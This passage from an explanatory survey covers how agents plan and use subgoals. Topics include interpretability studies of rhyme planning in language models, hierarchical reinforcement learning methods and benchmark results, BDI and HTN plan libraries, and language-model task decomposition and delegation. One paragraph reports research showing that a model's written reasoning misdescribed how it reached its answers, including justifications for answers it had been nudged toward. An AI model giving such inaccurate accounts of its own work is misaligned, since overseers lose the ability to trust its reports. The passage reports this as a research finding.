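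The attempt to change the agent's behaviour through these activations mostly failed. The researchers took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and copied them into the original run. Copying a single layer changed the chosen move in 0 of 456 attempts. Copying all layers together did change it, but this replaces so much information that it gives little evidence of where a subgoal or plan is stored. So far, probes can decode maps and plans from the activations, but nobody has shown that the model uses them in that form.

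### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a clearer case of a model working towards an internal target. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers can link to a concept.

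Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead. Injecting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems made the line end with the injected word in 70 percent of cases, and the words before it often changed to fit. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

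*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for this kind of planning. An internal representation must cause the model both to produce the target word (forward planning) and to prepare for that word in the text before it (backward planning). Decoding a future word is not enough, because a probe could also predict the next number in a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning.

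The simplest test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off the largest model's "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features helped smaller models that had chosen wrongly.

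In rhyming couplets, the models represented a rhyme in advance but seldom used it to shape the words before it. Changing the 14-billion-parameter model's rhyme features at the end of the first line made it use the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to reach.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, came to a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Changing the activations at one position near the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it. Gemma2 9B, for example, went from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the ending. All the models restored the original rhyme more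 often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line already led towards that rhyme.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they checked whether the line helped, which could have hidden a small benefit. Maar and colleagues let the model finish the line without that steering. But in most of their models, the effective place to intervene was the last word of the first line. A change there may work much like replacing that word in the prompt. The model could then attend to the changed word when it produces the rhyme, without having selected a rhyme in advance.

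Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by comparing the last word of a line with the line break after it. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. In the larger models, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In every other model, including the 70-billion-weight Llama, the effect was close to zero, although replacing the activations at the last word usually did change the rhyme.

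In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another. The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of poems, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 78 percent, but the contrast with the other models is still large. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but got the rhyme they used from somewhere else, so relying on a successful probe would have led to the wrong conclusion about where the target was stored. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

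### Subgoals written in the reasoning

A language-model agent can also keep its subgoals in its own text. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), a planner first writes four subgoals, such as the main stages of a household task. The list stays at the start of the model's input. On each turn, the model describes the subgoal it is working on, reflects on it and writes an action.

The list is easy to read and edit, and the model does not have to keep it in its activations between turns. But the software extracts only the action from the model's response, so the action need not serve the subgoal the model named.

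Written reasoning can also misstate how a model reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. In fact, one pathway in the network had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. In such cases, the answer may have shaped the written steps.

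The text in a model's context still influences what it writes next. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well two models' activations predicted their later output as they generated random samples. Predictions were much worse for output further ahead, but they improved as more of the model's own output accumulated in its context. The paper interprets this as the model increasingly following its own inferred plan. However, a sequence that has settled into a pattern, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, is easier to predict whether or not the model plans.

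Researchers can directly test whether a written subgoal guides a model's behaviour by editing it. If the delivery robot's reasoning contains "charge first, then deliver", a researcher can swap the two steps and let the model continue from there. If the robot then heads for the desk, the written steps were guiding its behaviour. If it still drives to the dock, something else was guiding it, perhaps the battery reading or a habit from training.

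## Splitting a distant goal into subgoals in reinforcement learning

The flat methods in the OGBench tests often failed when the goal was hundreds of steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal 500 steps away has a value of about 0.0066, and one step towards it adds only about 0.00007. An error of 0.001 in the learned values would be about 15 times that increase. For a subgoal 25 steps away, the value is about 0.78 and one step adds about 0.008, which is eight times the same error. An agent can therefore tell good steps from bad ones much more easily if it heads for a nearby subgoal.

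This argument assumes that errors do not shrink along with the values. One step changes the value by 1 percent in both cases, so the distant goal would be no harder if the errors were also a fixed percentage of the value. Zhang adds the condition that the two behaviours being compared earn the same rewards until a moment T steps away, when one may reach the goal and the other may not. Their values then differ by at most γ^T, but the difference can be larger if one of them could arrive much sooner.

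### The effect of noise on one level and on two

Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, worked out the argument for an agent that moves left or right along a line. Each step costs 1 and there is no discounting, so the true value of a square is minus its distance from the goal. The learned value has a random error whose typical size is a fixed share σ of that distance. Suppose the goal is 100 steps to the right and σ is 10 percent:

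- A flat policy compares the two neighbouring squares, which are 99 and 101 steps from the goal. Their true values differ by 2, but the noise in the difference is typically about 14. The policy picks the wrong direction 44 percent of the time.
- An upper policy compares a subgoal 10 steps to the right with one 10 steps to the left. The noise is still about 14, but the true difference is 20, so the policy is wrong 8 percent of the time.
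- A lower policy compares the neighbouring squares again, but with the subgoal 10 steps away as its target. The true difference is 2 and the noise is only about 1.4, so it is also wrong 8 percent of the time.

The two-level agent therefore takes a wrong step at most 16 percent of the time, although both levels use the same noisy value function. For a goal T steps away and subgoals k steps away, the formulas are

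flat error = Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

two-level error ≤ Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The calculation treats the errors at different squares as independent. In a smooth network, neighbouring squares tend to have similar errors, which partly cancel when their values are compared, so the flat policy may do better than calculated. Park and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested image-based mazes and found that the learned values became noisier with distance. For goals at least 50 steps away in unfamiliar mazes, their two-level agent chose the correct action 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for a flat agent.

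A fixed subgoal distance does not solve the problem for every goal. Ke, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the upper policy still has to compare values for the distant goal. If the goal in the example is 1,000 steps away and the subgoals stay 10 steps away, the upper policy picks the wrong direction 44 percent of the time, as often as the flat policy does when the goal is 100 steps away.

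### Options and two-level training

An option is a learned behaviour that an agent can choose as if it were a single action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined it by three parts:

⟨I, π, β⟩

The set I contains the states in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows, and β(s) is the probability that it stops in state s. For the delivery robot's option "go to the dock", I could contain every square with a clear route to the dock. β would be 1 at the dock and perhaps 0.01 elsewhere, so that the option eventually ends if something blocks the robot's way.

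If an option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in s′, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, o) towards

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_(k−1) + γ^k max Q(s′, o′)

where the maximum is over the options available in s′. With options that last 25 steps, a goal 500 steps away is only 20 decisions away.

A goal-conditioned policy can supply a whole family of options, one for each subgoal. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, describe the usual two-level agent, which works like this:

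1. The upper policy looks at the state and proposes a subgoal, such as a position eight squares to the east.
2. The lower policy acts for a fixed number of steps. At each step, its reward is minus its distance from the subgoal, whether or not this helps the delivery.
3. The upper policy receives the total task reward from those steps and updates its estimate for the proposed subgoal, treating the whole stretch as one action.
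4. The upper policy proposes the next subgoal.

The two levels interfere with each other's training because they learn at the same time. Early in training, the upper policy may set the storeroom as a subgoal and the robot may end up in the lobby. The upper policy learns that this subgoal is useless, but the lower policy may later be able to reach the storeroom every time, which makes the old record misleading. The lower policy trains only on the subgoals it receives, and these change as the upper policy learns.

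Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, relabel the upper policy's actions. If the lower policy misses its subgoal and the robot ends up in the lobby, the program records that the upper policy proposed the lobby. The upper policy can then still learn how useful it is to be in the lobby. This record stays accurate as long as the lower policy learns to reach the lobby. The program also relabels the lower policy's goals, as in hindsight experience replay. However, relabelled records never contain a missed subgoal, so the upper policy could keep proposing impossible ones. Levy and colleagues therefore test some subgoals with random exploration switched off, and penalize the upper policy if the lower policy misses them.

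In one example, an agent starts on square 1 of a row of five squares and must reach square 5. Assume that it always happens to move right. A flat agent with one-step updates learns only the value of the last move in the first episode, then one more move in each further episode, so it needs four episodes. A two-level agent with two-step subgoals learns to go from square 3 to square 5 in the first episode and from square 1 to square 3 in the second. On a row of nine squares, without the assumption about moving right, a flat agent took eight episodes to succeed almost every time, while an agent with two layers of subgoals took three.

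Dayan and Hinton described having one level set tasks for another in the early 1990s and called it feudal reinforcement learning. Vezhnevets and colleagues implemented it with neural networks in 2017. In HIRO, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, the higher level proposes target states for a simulated robot to reach. HIQL, from 2023, learns from fixed recordings, so changes at one level no longer affect the other's training data.

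### Ways to choose the subgoal

HIQL learns to propose subgoals by imitation. Its upper policy imitates the state that came k steps later in a recorded run, and its lower policy imitates the recorded action. Both give more weight to examples that the value function rates as progress. For the upper policy, the weight is

exp(b[V(s_(t+k), g) − V(s_t, g)])

where b controls how strongly progress counts. The upper policy does not need to know which actions the recorded agent took, so it can learn from videos. When Park and colleagues removed the actions from 75 percent of the runs, the score in a large ant maze stayed at about 88 percent, but in an even larger maze it fell from 53 to 38 percent.

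Another approach is to look for a midpoint. Among the candidate waypoints w, the agent picks the one that minimizes

max{d(s, w), d(w, g)}

which is the longer of the two remaining legs. Suppose the robot could go from the dock to the desk through a junction, with legs of 12 and 30 steps, or through the lobby, with legs of 22 and 23. The rule picks the lobby because its longer leg is only 23 steps, although the whole route is three steps longer.

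Ke and colleagues apply this rule repeatedly. If the lobby is too far away, their planner finds a waypoint on the way there, then one on the way to that waypoint, until the estimated distance to the latest waypoint is within a threshold or the planner reaches a maximum number of rounds. If each round cuts the distance to 60 percent, six rounds reduce 500 steps to about 23. The planner can tolerate large errors because it does not need the exact midpoint. In a 500-step task where a cut to 60 percent is enough and a perfect midpoint is among the candidates, its first choice will be good enough even if the scores are wrong by almost 25 steps. But the recordings must contain suitable waypoints, and the planner will stop too early if the value function underestimates a distance.

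In graph search, the agent treats each remembered state as a node and links two nodes if the learned distance between them is short. It then searches for the shortest path to the goal and takes the first node on that path as its subgoal. The search adds up only short distances, which tend to be more accurate than long ones. However, because it looks for the smallest total, it is likely to use any link whose distance is underestimated, such as one between the two sides of a thin wall. Zhang notes that such graphs are also hard to build and search when the states are continuous and have many dimensions.

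*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026) uses a single network, CoGHP, to produce a chain of subgoals followed by an action. The network starts with the subgoal furthest from the agent and works back towards it, and each output can depend on all the earlier ones. The subgoals are embeddings of states, and their training targets come from fixed intervals along recorded runs.

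Choi and colleagues compared CoGHP with HIQL and two newer methods, OTA and SAW. OTA keeps HIQL's two levels but trains the value function over several steps at a time. SAW uses policies that receive subgoals to train a flat policy, which then acts without subgoals. The table shows the percentage of successful test runs on OGBench. The cube tasks use noisier recordings than those in the earlier OGBench table, so the cube figures in the two tables are not comparable.

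| Task | Best of five older flat methods | HIQL | OTA | SAW | CoGHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 83 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| Ant, giant maze | 16 | 65 | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Point, giant maze | 68 | 46 | 72 | 68 | 79 |
| One cube | 99 | 41 | 33 | 77 | 97 |
| Two cubes | 23 | 2 | 4 | 19 | 54 |
| Three cubes | 9 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 42 |
| Drawer, window, buttons and cube | 51 | 38 | 20 | 63 | 78 |

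In the giant ant maze, all four newer methods far outperform the older flat ones, and CoGHP and OTA roughly tie. But in the one-cube task, HIQL does much worse than the best flat method. Choi and colleagues attribute this to HIQL's lower policy, which may place the cube imprecisely because it receives the subgoal but not the final goal, while CoGHP's action depends on both.

The chain of subgoals does not seem to explain CoGHP's lead in manipulation. When Choi and colleagues varied the number of subgoals, two worked best in the giant ant maze, but one worked best with two cubes and in the drawer task. Ten subgoals reduced success in the large ant maze. In some tasks, the type of network mattered more than the number of subgoals. CoGHP passes information between its outputs with a simple fixed mixing layer, and replacing this design with a transformer cut success with three cubes from 42 to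 2 percent.

### Subgoals that move one object at a time

If the task is to rearrange three cubes, a subgoal that moves only one is easier to reach than one that moves all three. Training like HIQL's does not favour such subgoals. If the red cube moves first in some recorded runs and the blue cube moves first in others, a network that outputs a single weighted average will propose moving both cubes part of the way, a subgoal that may not match any run.

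Haramati and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates a subgoal by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. Each subgoal can follow one of the recorded alternatives instead of averaging them. Since the model handles each object separately, it can copy objects that should stay where they are into the subgoal unchanged. In one three-cube task, its subgoals moved an average of 1.36 cubes, compared with 2.96 for those of a network trained by weighted averaging.

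The agent samples several candidate subgoals and discards those whose value from the current state is below a threshold, since the lower policy may not be able to reach them. It then picks the remaining candidate closest to the final goal. The next table shows the effect of adding these subgoals to the same lower policy. The block-pushing row gives the share of the target area that the blocks cover, and the other rows give success rates.

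| Task | Without subgoals | With subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Three cubes, exact states | 51.5 | 82.5 |
| Three cubes, images | 25.0 | 64.3 |
| Stacking cubes, exact states | 29.0 | 43.5 |
| Drawer, window, button and cube, images | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| Pushing blocks, images | 31.6 | 61.4 |

The filter matters in the hardest task, rearranging three cubes from images. Without it, the agent picked the candidate subgoal closest to the final goal, whether or not it was reachable, and success fell to 46.3 percent, below the 57.3 percent achieved by picking a candidate at random. In block pushing, the choice of candidate made little difference, so most of the gain there came from having subgoals at all. Subgoals also helped with more objects than the agent had seen in training. With six cubes and exact states, they raised success from 10.5 to 25.7 percent, though most attempts still failed.

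### When the agent moves on

An agent also needs a rule for when to move on from a subgoal. In the tests by Nachum and colleagues, HIRO received a new subgoal every 10 steps, whether or not it had reached the last one. Levy and colleagues' agent moves on when it reaches the subgoal or after a fixed number of steps, whichever comes first. Haramati and colleagues keep each subgoal for a fixed time, but send the agent straight to the final goal if it is already at least as close to it as the proposed subgoal is. In the analysis of HIQL, the agent chooses a new subgoal at every step and never needs to reach one.

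Moving on at a fixed time works less well when the next stage depends on the last one. For example, a robot cannot put a shoe into a box that is still closed. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso et al., 2026) uses 25 demonstration videos per task to train a reward that measures how close the objects are to their final arrangement. This reward rises in jumps, such as when the box opens, and the system divides the task into stages at these jumps. For each stage, it trains a policy and a classifier that detects when the stage is complete, then switches to the next policy when the classifier detects completion.

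Over four simulated tasks, this approach succeeded 74.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 49.0 percent for hand-written stages and rewards and 0 percent for a single hand-written reward for the whole task. In the shoe task, the robot opened the box in 96.0 percent of runs, also placed the first shoe in 88.7 percent, and finished in 81.5 percent. Without the bonus for completing a stage, it never finished.

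These figures do not isolate the effect of splitting the task. Each stage policy started training near states where the previous stage would end, so it did not have to discover the earlier stages first. A motion planner also moved the arm into position between stages.

### Why subgoals help

If the agent observes the full state, a flat policy can be as good as any two-level policy, so subgoals can help only by making a good policy easier to find. Nachum and colleagues tested two main explanations for why subgoals help. The upper policy might learn faster because it makes fewer and more meaningful decisions. Or the agent might explore better, because a robot that heads for one place for 10 steps gets further than one that changes direction at random on every step.

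A simulated four-legged robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, or push a block to a target. HIRO learned all four versions of these tasks, while flat agents made hardly any progress. The researchers then trained a flat agent on data that came 30 percent from HIRO's runs and 70 percent from its own. Its updates also summed the rewards from three steps instead of using the reward from one. This agent roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse on the corridor. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but without HIRO's data still failed, so the improvement came from HIRO's data.

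In another test, the researchers copied only HIRO's style of exploration. They trained one flat agent to earn the task reward and another to reach random positions, and switched between them every few steps while collecting data. This pair matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Five flat agents that took turns at random also matched it on three. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from exploration and the rest from multi-step rewards. The five-square example fits this conclusion, since a flat agent that looked two steps ahead in its updates would also need only two episodes.

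But exploration cannot explain the OGBench results, because the benchmark is offline and no agent explores. The noise argument fits those results better, and OTA provides further evidence for it. Zhang, Ahn and colleagues (2025) traced failures of two-level agents to inaccurate values for distant goals, and designed OTA to shorten the horizon over which the value function learns. If each update spans 25 steps, information from a goal 500 steps away arrives after 20 updates instead of 500. OTA keeps the two levels, so its improvement over HIQL in the giant ant maze, from 65 to 77 percent, suggests that the shorter horizon itself helps. But OTA did worse than HIQL in the one-cube and drawer tasks.

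*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving the policy only the state, with no subgoals. Training requires a list of subgoals and a way to check each one. A critic, the network that estimates action values, learns a separate value for every subgoal from every recorded step. The policy learns to maximize a weighted sum of these values. By default, the sum includes only the subgoals after the current one, unless the current one is the last.

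Looking ahead in this way prevents short-sighted behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot takes the fastest route to the storeroom and arrives with 21 percent charge. It has reached its subgoal but cannot carry the parcel to the desk without breaking the battery rule. An agent that values only the current subgoal has no reason to charge first.

In simulated kitchen tasks, VADAR was the only method that reliably learned to load a dishwasher, and its success rate at soaking a pan was almost twice that of the next best method. In one experiment testing whether the critic was responsible, the critic learned about all the subgoals, but the policy used only the critic's value for the final goal. This agent still did much better on the kitchen tasks than one whose critic had learned from the final goal alone.

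The second experiment rules out differences in exploration. Saxena and colleagues froze a policy that had learned by imitation and trained both critics on the same demonstrations and the same runs of that policy. The policy then generated four courses of action at a time, and the critic picked one.

| Task | Frozen policy alone | Critic trained on the final goal | Critic trained on all subgoals |
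|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging tea things | 23 | 23 | 55 |
| Hanging a tool | 32 | 44 | 77 |

The gains in the pan task were smaller. In this experiment, the agent also checked which subgoals were complete while it was running, so the second critic had extra information during testing as well as training.

These results support using subgoals in training, but they do not show that a policy performs better without subgoals as input. When Saxena and colleagues gave a policy the current subgoal as an input, along with VADAR's critic and weighted sum, it performed nearly as well as VADAR on the pan task. When the policy used only the current subgoal, it did no better with VADAR's critic than ordinary subgoal methods. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that the critic learns useful features from nearby subgoals and reuses them for the final goal.

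SAW, whose policy is also flat, succeeded 73 percent of the time in the giant ant maze, close to the rates of the methods that produce subgoals while acting. Zhang's RSIQL, which uses intermediate states only to adjust the training reward, succeeded 20 percent of the time there. Whether an agent can do without subgoals while acting therefore seems to depend heavily on how it uses them in training.

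The choice also affects how much control people have over the finished agent. If the delivery robot used HIQL, its owner could replace the proposed subgoal "key" with "dock", and the lower policy would head for the dock. A robot trained with VADAR has no subgoal input, even though its designers specified every subgoal.

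## Splitting a task with plan libraries and with language models

HIQL and similar agents learn from recorded runs to propose target states as subgoals. People usually split a task into steps described in words, such as "open the storeroom", "pick up the parcel" and "take it to the desk". A BDI programmer writes these steps into a plan library in advance, while a language model can write them when it receives the task.

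### Two plans for one goal

In AgentSpeak, the BDI language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, programmers write a plan's triggering event, the condition for using it (its context) and its body in this form:

trigger : context <- body

The trigger is usually a new goal. The delivery robot might have these three plans, two of which are rival ways to open the storeroom:

```
+!parcel_on_desk : true
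    <- !storeroom_open; pick_up(parcel); !at(desk); put_down(parcel).

+!storeroom_open : key_at(P)
    <- !at(P); pick_up(key); !at(storeroom); unlock(storeroom).

+!storeroom_open : porter_on_duty
    <- !at(reception); ask_porter(storeroom); !at(storeroom).
```

The sign "+!" marks a new goal, and "!" marks a subgoal that needs its own plan. The other steps are actions. P is a variable, so if the robot believes key_at(cabinet), it goes to the cabinet. In the third plan, the porter unlocks the door remotely.

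A change in beliefs, such as a drop in the robot's charge, can also trigger an AgentSpeak plan, so the robot may be carrying out a plan that isn't tied to any stated goal. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which only a goal can trigger a plan, so every intention belongs to an explicit goal.

Together, the three plans form a goal-plan tree:

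- Goal: parcel on desk
  - Plan: collect and carry
    - Subgoal: storeroom open
      - Key plan, if the robot knows where the key is
      - Porter plan, if the porter is on duty
    - Action: pick up the parcel
    - Subgoal: at the desk
    - Action: put down the parcel

An agent can achieve a goal by completing any one of the goal's plans, but it must carry out every step of the plan it chooses. A small plan library can therefore cover many situations. If every goal has two plans, and every plan above the lowest level has two subgoals, a tree with four levels of goals contains 170 plans but 32,768 ways to achieve the top goal. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses such trees to explain why an agent did one thing rather than another, such as going to the porter instead of the cabinet.

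Suppose somebody has taken the key from the cabinet without the robot's knowledge. In a typical BDI system, the delivery then goes as follows:

1. The robot adopts the goal "parcel on desk" and starts the delivery plan, whose first step is the subgoal "storeroom open".
2. The contexts of both storeroom plans hold. The program picks the key plan, and the robot drives to the cabinet.
3. The action pick_up(key) fails. The program drops the key plan but keeps the delivery plan, which is still waiting for the storeroom.
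4. The program returns to the subgoal and checks the porter plan's context against its current beliefs. The porter is on duty, so the robot drives to reception.
5. The porter unlocks the door. The robot drives to the storeroom, and the delivery plan continues with picking up the parcel.

*Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) describes this return to the goal as backtracking, but the robot does not undo anything. It is still at the cabinet, with less charge than before. If the porter had gone home, the subgoal would have failed, so the delivery plan would have failed too. The program would then have looked for another way to get the parcel onto the desk, found none, and given up the goal.

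### Looking ahead through the tree

The program in this example chooses a plan without checking its consequences. Suppose the robot has 50 percent charge. Fetching the key and driving to the storeroom uses 18 percent, the porter plan's route through reception uses 12 percent, and the trip from the storeroom to the desk uses 14 percent. If the key is in its place, the key plan works, but the robot would reach the desk with 18 percent and break the battery rule. The porter plan would have left it with 24 percent.

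Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning would find this problem before the robot moved. An HTN planner also has a library of ways to split tasks, called methods, and a description of each action's preconditions and effects. It splits the task until only actions remain, then checks whether they can run in some order from the current state. If not, it tries another method. A method can also require a condition to hold at every moment between two steps, which is enough to express the battery rule for one delivery.

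De Silva (2018) explains in *Addendum to "HTN Acting"* that HTN planning can guarantee that the agent achieves its goal if no action fails and nothing else interferes. A BDI agent has no such guarantee but can respond quickly when the world changes. An HTN planner that wrongly believed the key was in the cabinet could still produce a plan that failed there.

De Silva's own system uses HTN methods but acts while it is still splitting the task. For each task it has split, it stores the methods it has not tried. In his example, a Mars rover has to process images and transfer soil data to a lander. It can either drive to the lander and deliver a soil sample as well, or send only the data by radio. If it processes the images first, its battery will be too low to drive there. The system can then switch to the radio method, although the lander won't get the sample.

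Other researchers added planning to BDI languages. *Hierarchical Planning in BDI Agent Programming Languages* (Sardina, de Silva and Padgham, 2006) built HTN-style planning into the language. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) combined ordinary BDI goals, declarative goals and goals that call for planning in one language. A programmer could then reserve lookahead for tasks in which a wrong first step has serious consequences.

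### Four ways to split a task with a language model

A language-model agent can split a task for which nobody has written a plan. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, distinguish agents that plan once, agents that revise the plan at every step, and agents that revise it only when they run into trouble. ADaPT, a 2023 system by Prasad and colleagues, belongs to the last group. An agent can also pass subtasks to other instances of a model, called subagents. The missing key would affect each design differently:

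| Method | When the model splits the task | What happens when the key is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan in advance | Once, before acting | The list has no alternative. The model carrying it out may improvise, repeat the step or skip it. |
| One step at a time | Before every action | The model sees the empty cabinet and can choose a different step, but it has to keep track of what it has already done. |
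| Splitting after failure | When an attempt at a subtask fails | The model splits "open the storeroom" into smaller steps, such as finding out who has the key. |
| Delegation | When it hands out subtasks | A subagent reports the problem, and the main model decides whether to try again, ask another subagent or change the plan. |

Subagents often have different roles. The sample instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, list a planner, an explorer that can only read, and a coder that can write files and run commands. To produce three independent monthly summaries, the main model should start three coders in parallel, each responsible for its own document.

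In all four designs, someone or something has to detect the failure. A BDI program gets an explicit signal when an action fails, whereas a language model often has to infer the failure from a web page or a subagent's report.

### Ordered subgoals and other plan formats

Zambrano and colleagues tested whether the form of a written plan affects how well an agent carries it out. They first had an agent without a planning module attempt 381 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The agent attempted each task 25 times, five with each of five models. It always succeeded on 14 tasks and always failed on 158. The researchers used the tasks it always failed for their main experiment with their system, PlanAhead.

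A planner model receives the task and a screenshot of the first page, and writes one plan. An executor model then follows this plan for up to 30 actions. The researchers used three models from 2025 in both roles, which gives nine pairs. They compared four formats:

- an ordered list of subgoals
- a checklist of requirements in no fixed order
- pseudocode with conditions and loops
- a narrative paragraph

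Each pair attempted every task five times with each format. The achievement rate is the share of tasks that a pair solved at least once. Solved-task consistency is the share of runs on those tasks that succeeded. Multiplying the two gives the ordinary success rate. The table shows the achievement rates in percent.

| Planner | Executor | Ordered subgoals | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
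| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 7.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 5.1 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 3.2 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
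| GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

Ordered subgoals did best or tied for best with four of the nine model pairs, and another format did better with each of the other five. Ordered subgoals produced the highest achievement rate, 10.7 percent, but the pair that reached it solved those tasks in only 47 percent of runs, so its success rate was 5.1 percent. Narrative plans with Gemini in both roles had the highest success rate, 5.6 percent.

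These differences are small. Each task counts for 0.6 percentage points, and many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the results give little reason to prefer any one format for all models. The clearest pattern is that checklists had the highest achievement rate with all three planners when Qwen was the executor.

Zambrano and colleagues credit every success on the hard tasks to planning, because the agent without plans had failed 25 times. But that agent might have solved some of these tasks with more attempts. The number of tasks that no model had solved fell from 188 after one run per model to 158 after five, and was still falling. The planning agents together solved 45 of the 158 tasks, but had up to 195 attempts at each.

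A single agent that wrote a new ordered plan at every step had success rates of 2.1, 2.8 and 3.7 percent with the three models. Fixed ordered plans had success rates of 2.1, 2.1 and 3.0 percent when one model filled both roles. With Qwen and Gemini, the replanning agent solved more tasks at least once but was less consistent.

### Goals with explicit prerequisites

A language model may list every step of a task but in the wrong order. *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* (Leung, Wang and Shen, 2025) addresses this by giving the model a graph in which each node is a goal and each edge links a goal to a prerequisite. To make a diamond axe in the game Minecraft, for example, the agent needs diamonds and sticks. To mine diamonds, it needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots and sticks. The system finds the requested goal in the graph, follows its prerequisites down to basic actions,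 and adds this part of the graph to the model's input as text.

Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, argue for such graphs and describe the original experiment in more detail. A language model extracted goals, with their preconditions and results, from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files, and the system merged goals that meant the same thing. The resulting graph had 703 nodes, while GraphRAG, a method that stores facts about entities and their relations, produced 12,388 from the same material.

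The test covered 66 tasks at seven levels of difficulty, with 30 runs per task. On the two hardest levels, which involved gold and diamond items, agents with the goal graph succeeded in 72.3 and 66.1 percent of runs using Llama 3.2-Vision, and in 72.2 and 31.7 percent using Gemma 3. No comparison method exceeded 7.5 percent on gold or 11.5 percent on diamond. The gap is far larger than any in the PlanAhead results, but Minecraft suits the method unusually well because its recipes specify exactly what each item requires.

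The graph does not set an order for goals that do not depend on each other. For example, the robot could charge its battery and get its storeroom key in either order before a delivery. A designer can present the graph as advice, or have software reject any action whose prerequisites are missing. Unlike an HTN library, the graph need not be complete or correct, and in the Minecraft tests it remained useful when the researchers added errors. But it cannot represent a loop, such as testing and fixing a program until it works. The 2026 paper has no new experiments, and its examples from medicine, software and manufacturing are untested.

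### Training a model to delegate

Developers usually tell a language model in its prompt how to use subagents. The Chinese company Moonshot instead used reinforcement learning to teach its model Kimi K2.5 how to use them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a main model, called the orchestrator, that decides when to create subagents and what to assign them. Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations.

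Freezing the subagents makes it easier to assign credit. Some subagents may do badly even when the final answer is correct, or do well even when it is wrong, so training them all at once would make it hard to determine which decisions to reinforce.

The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

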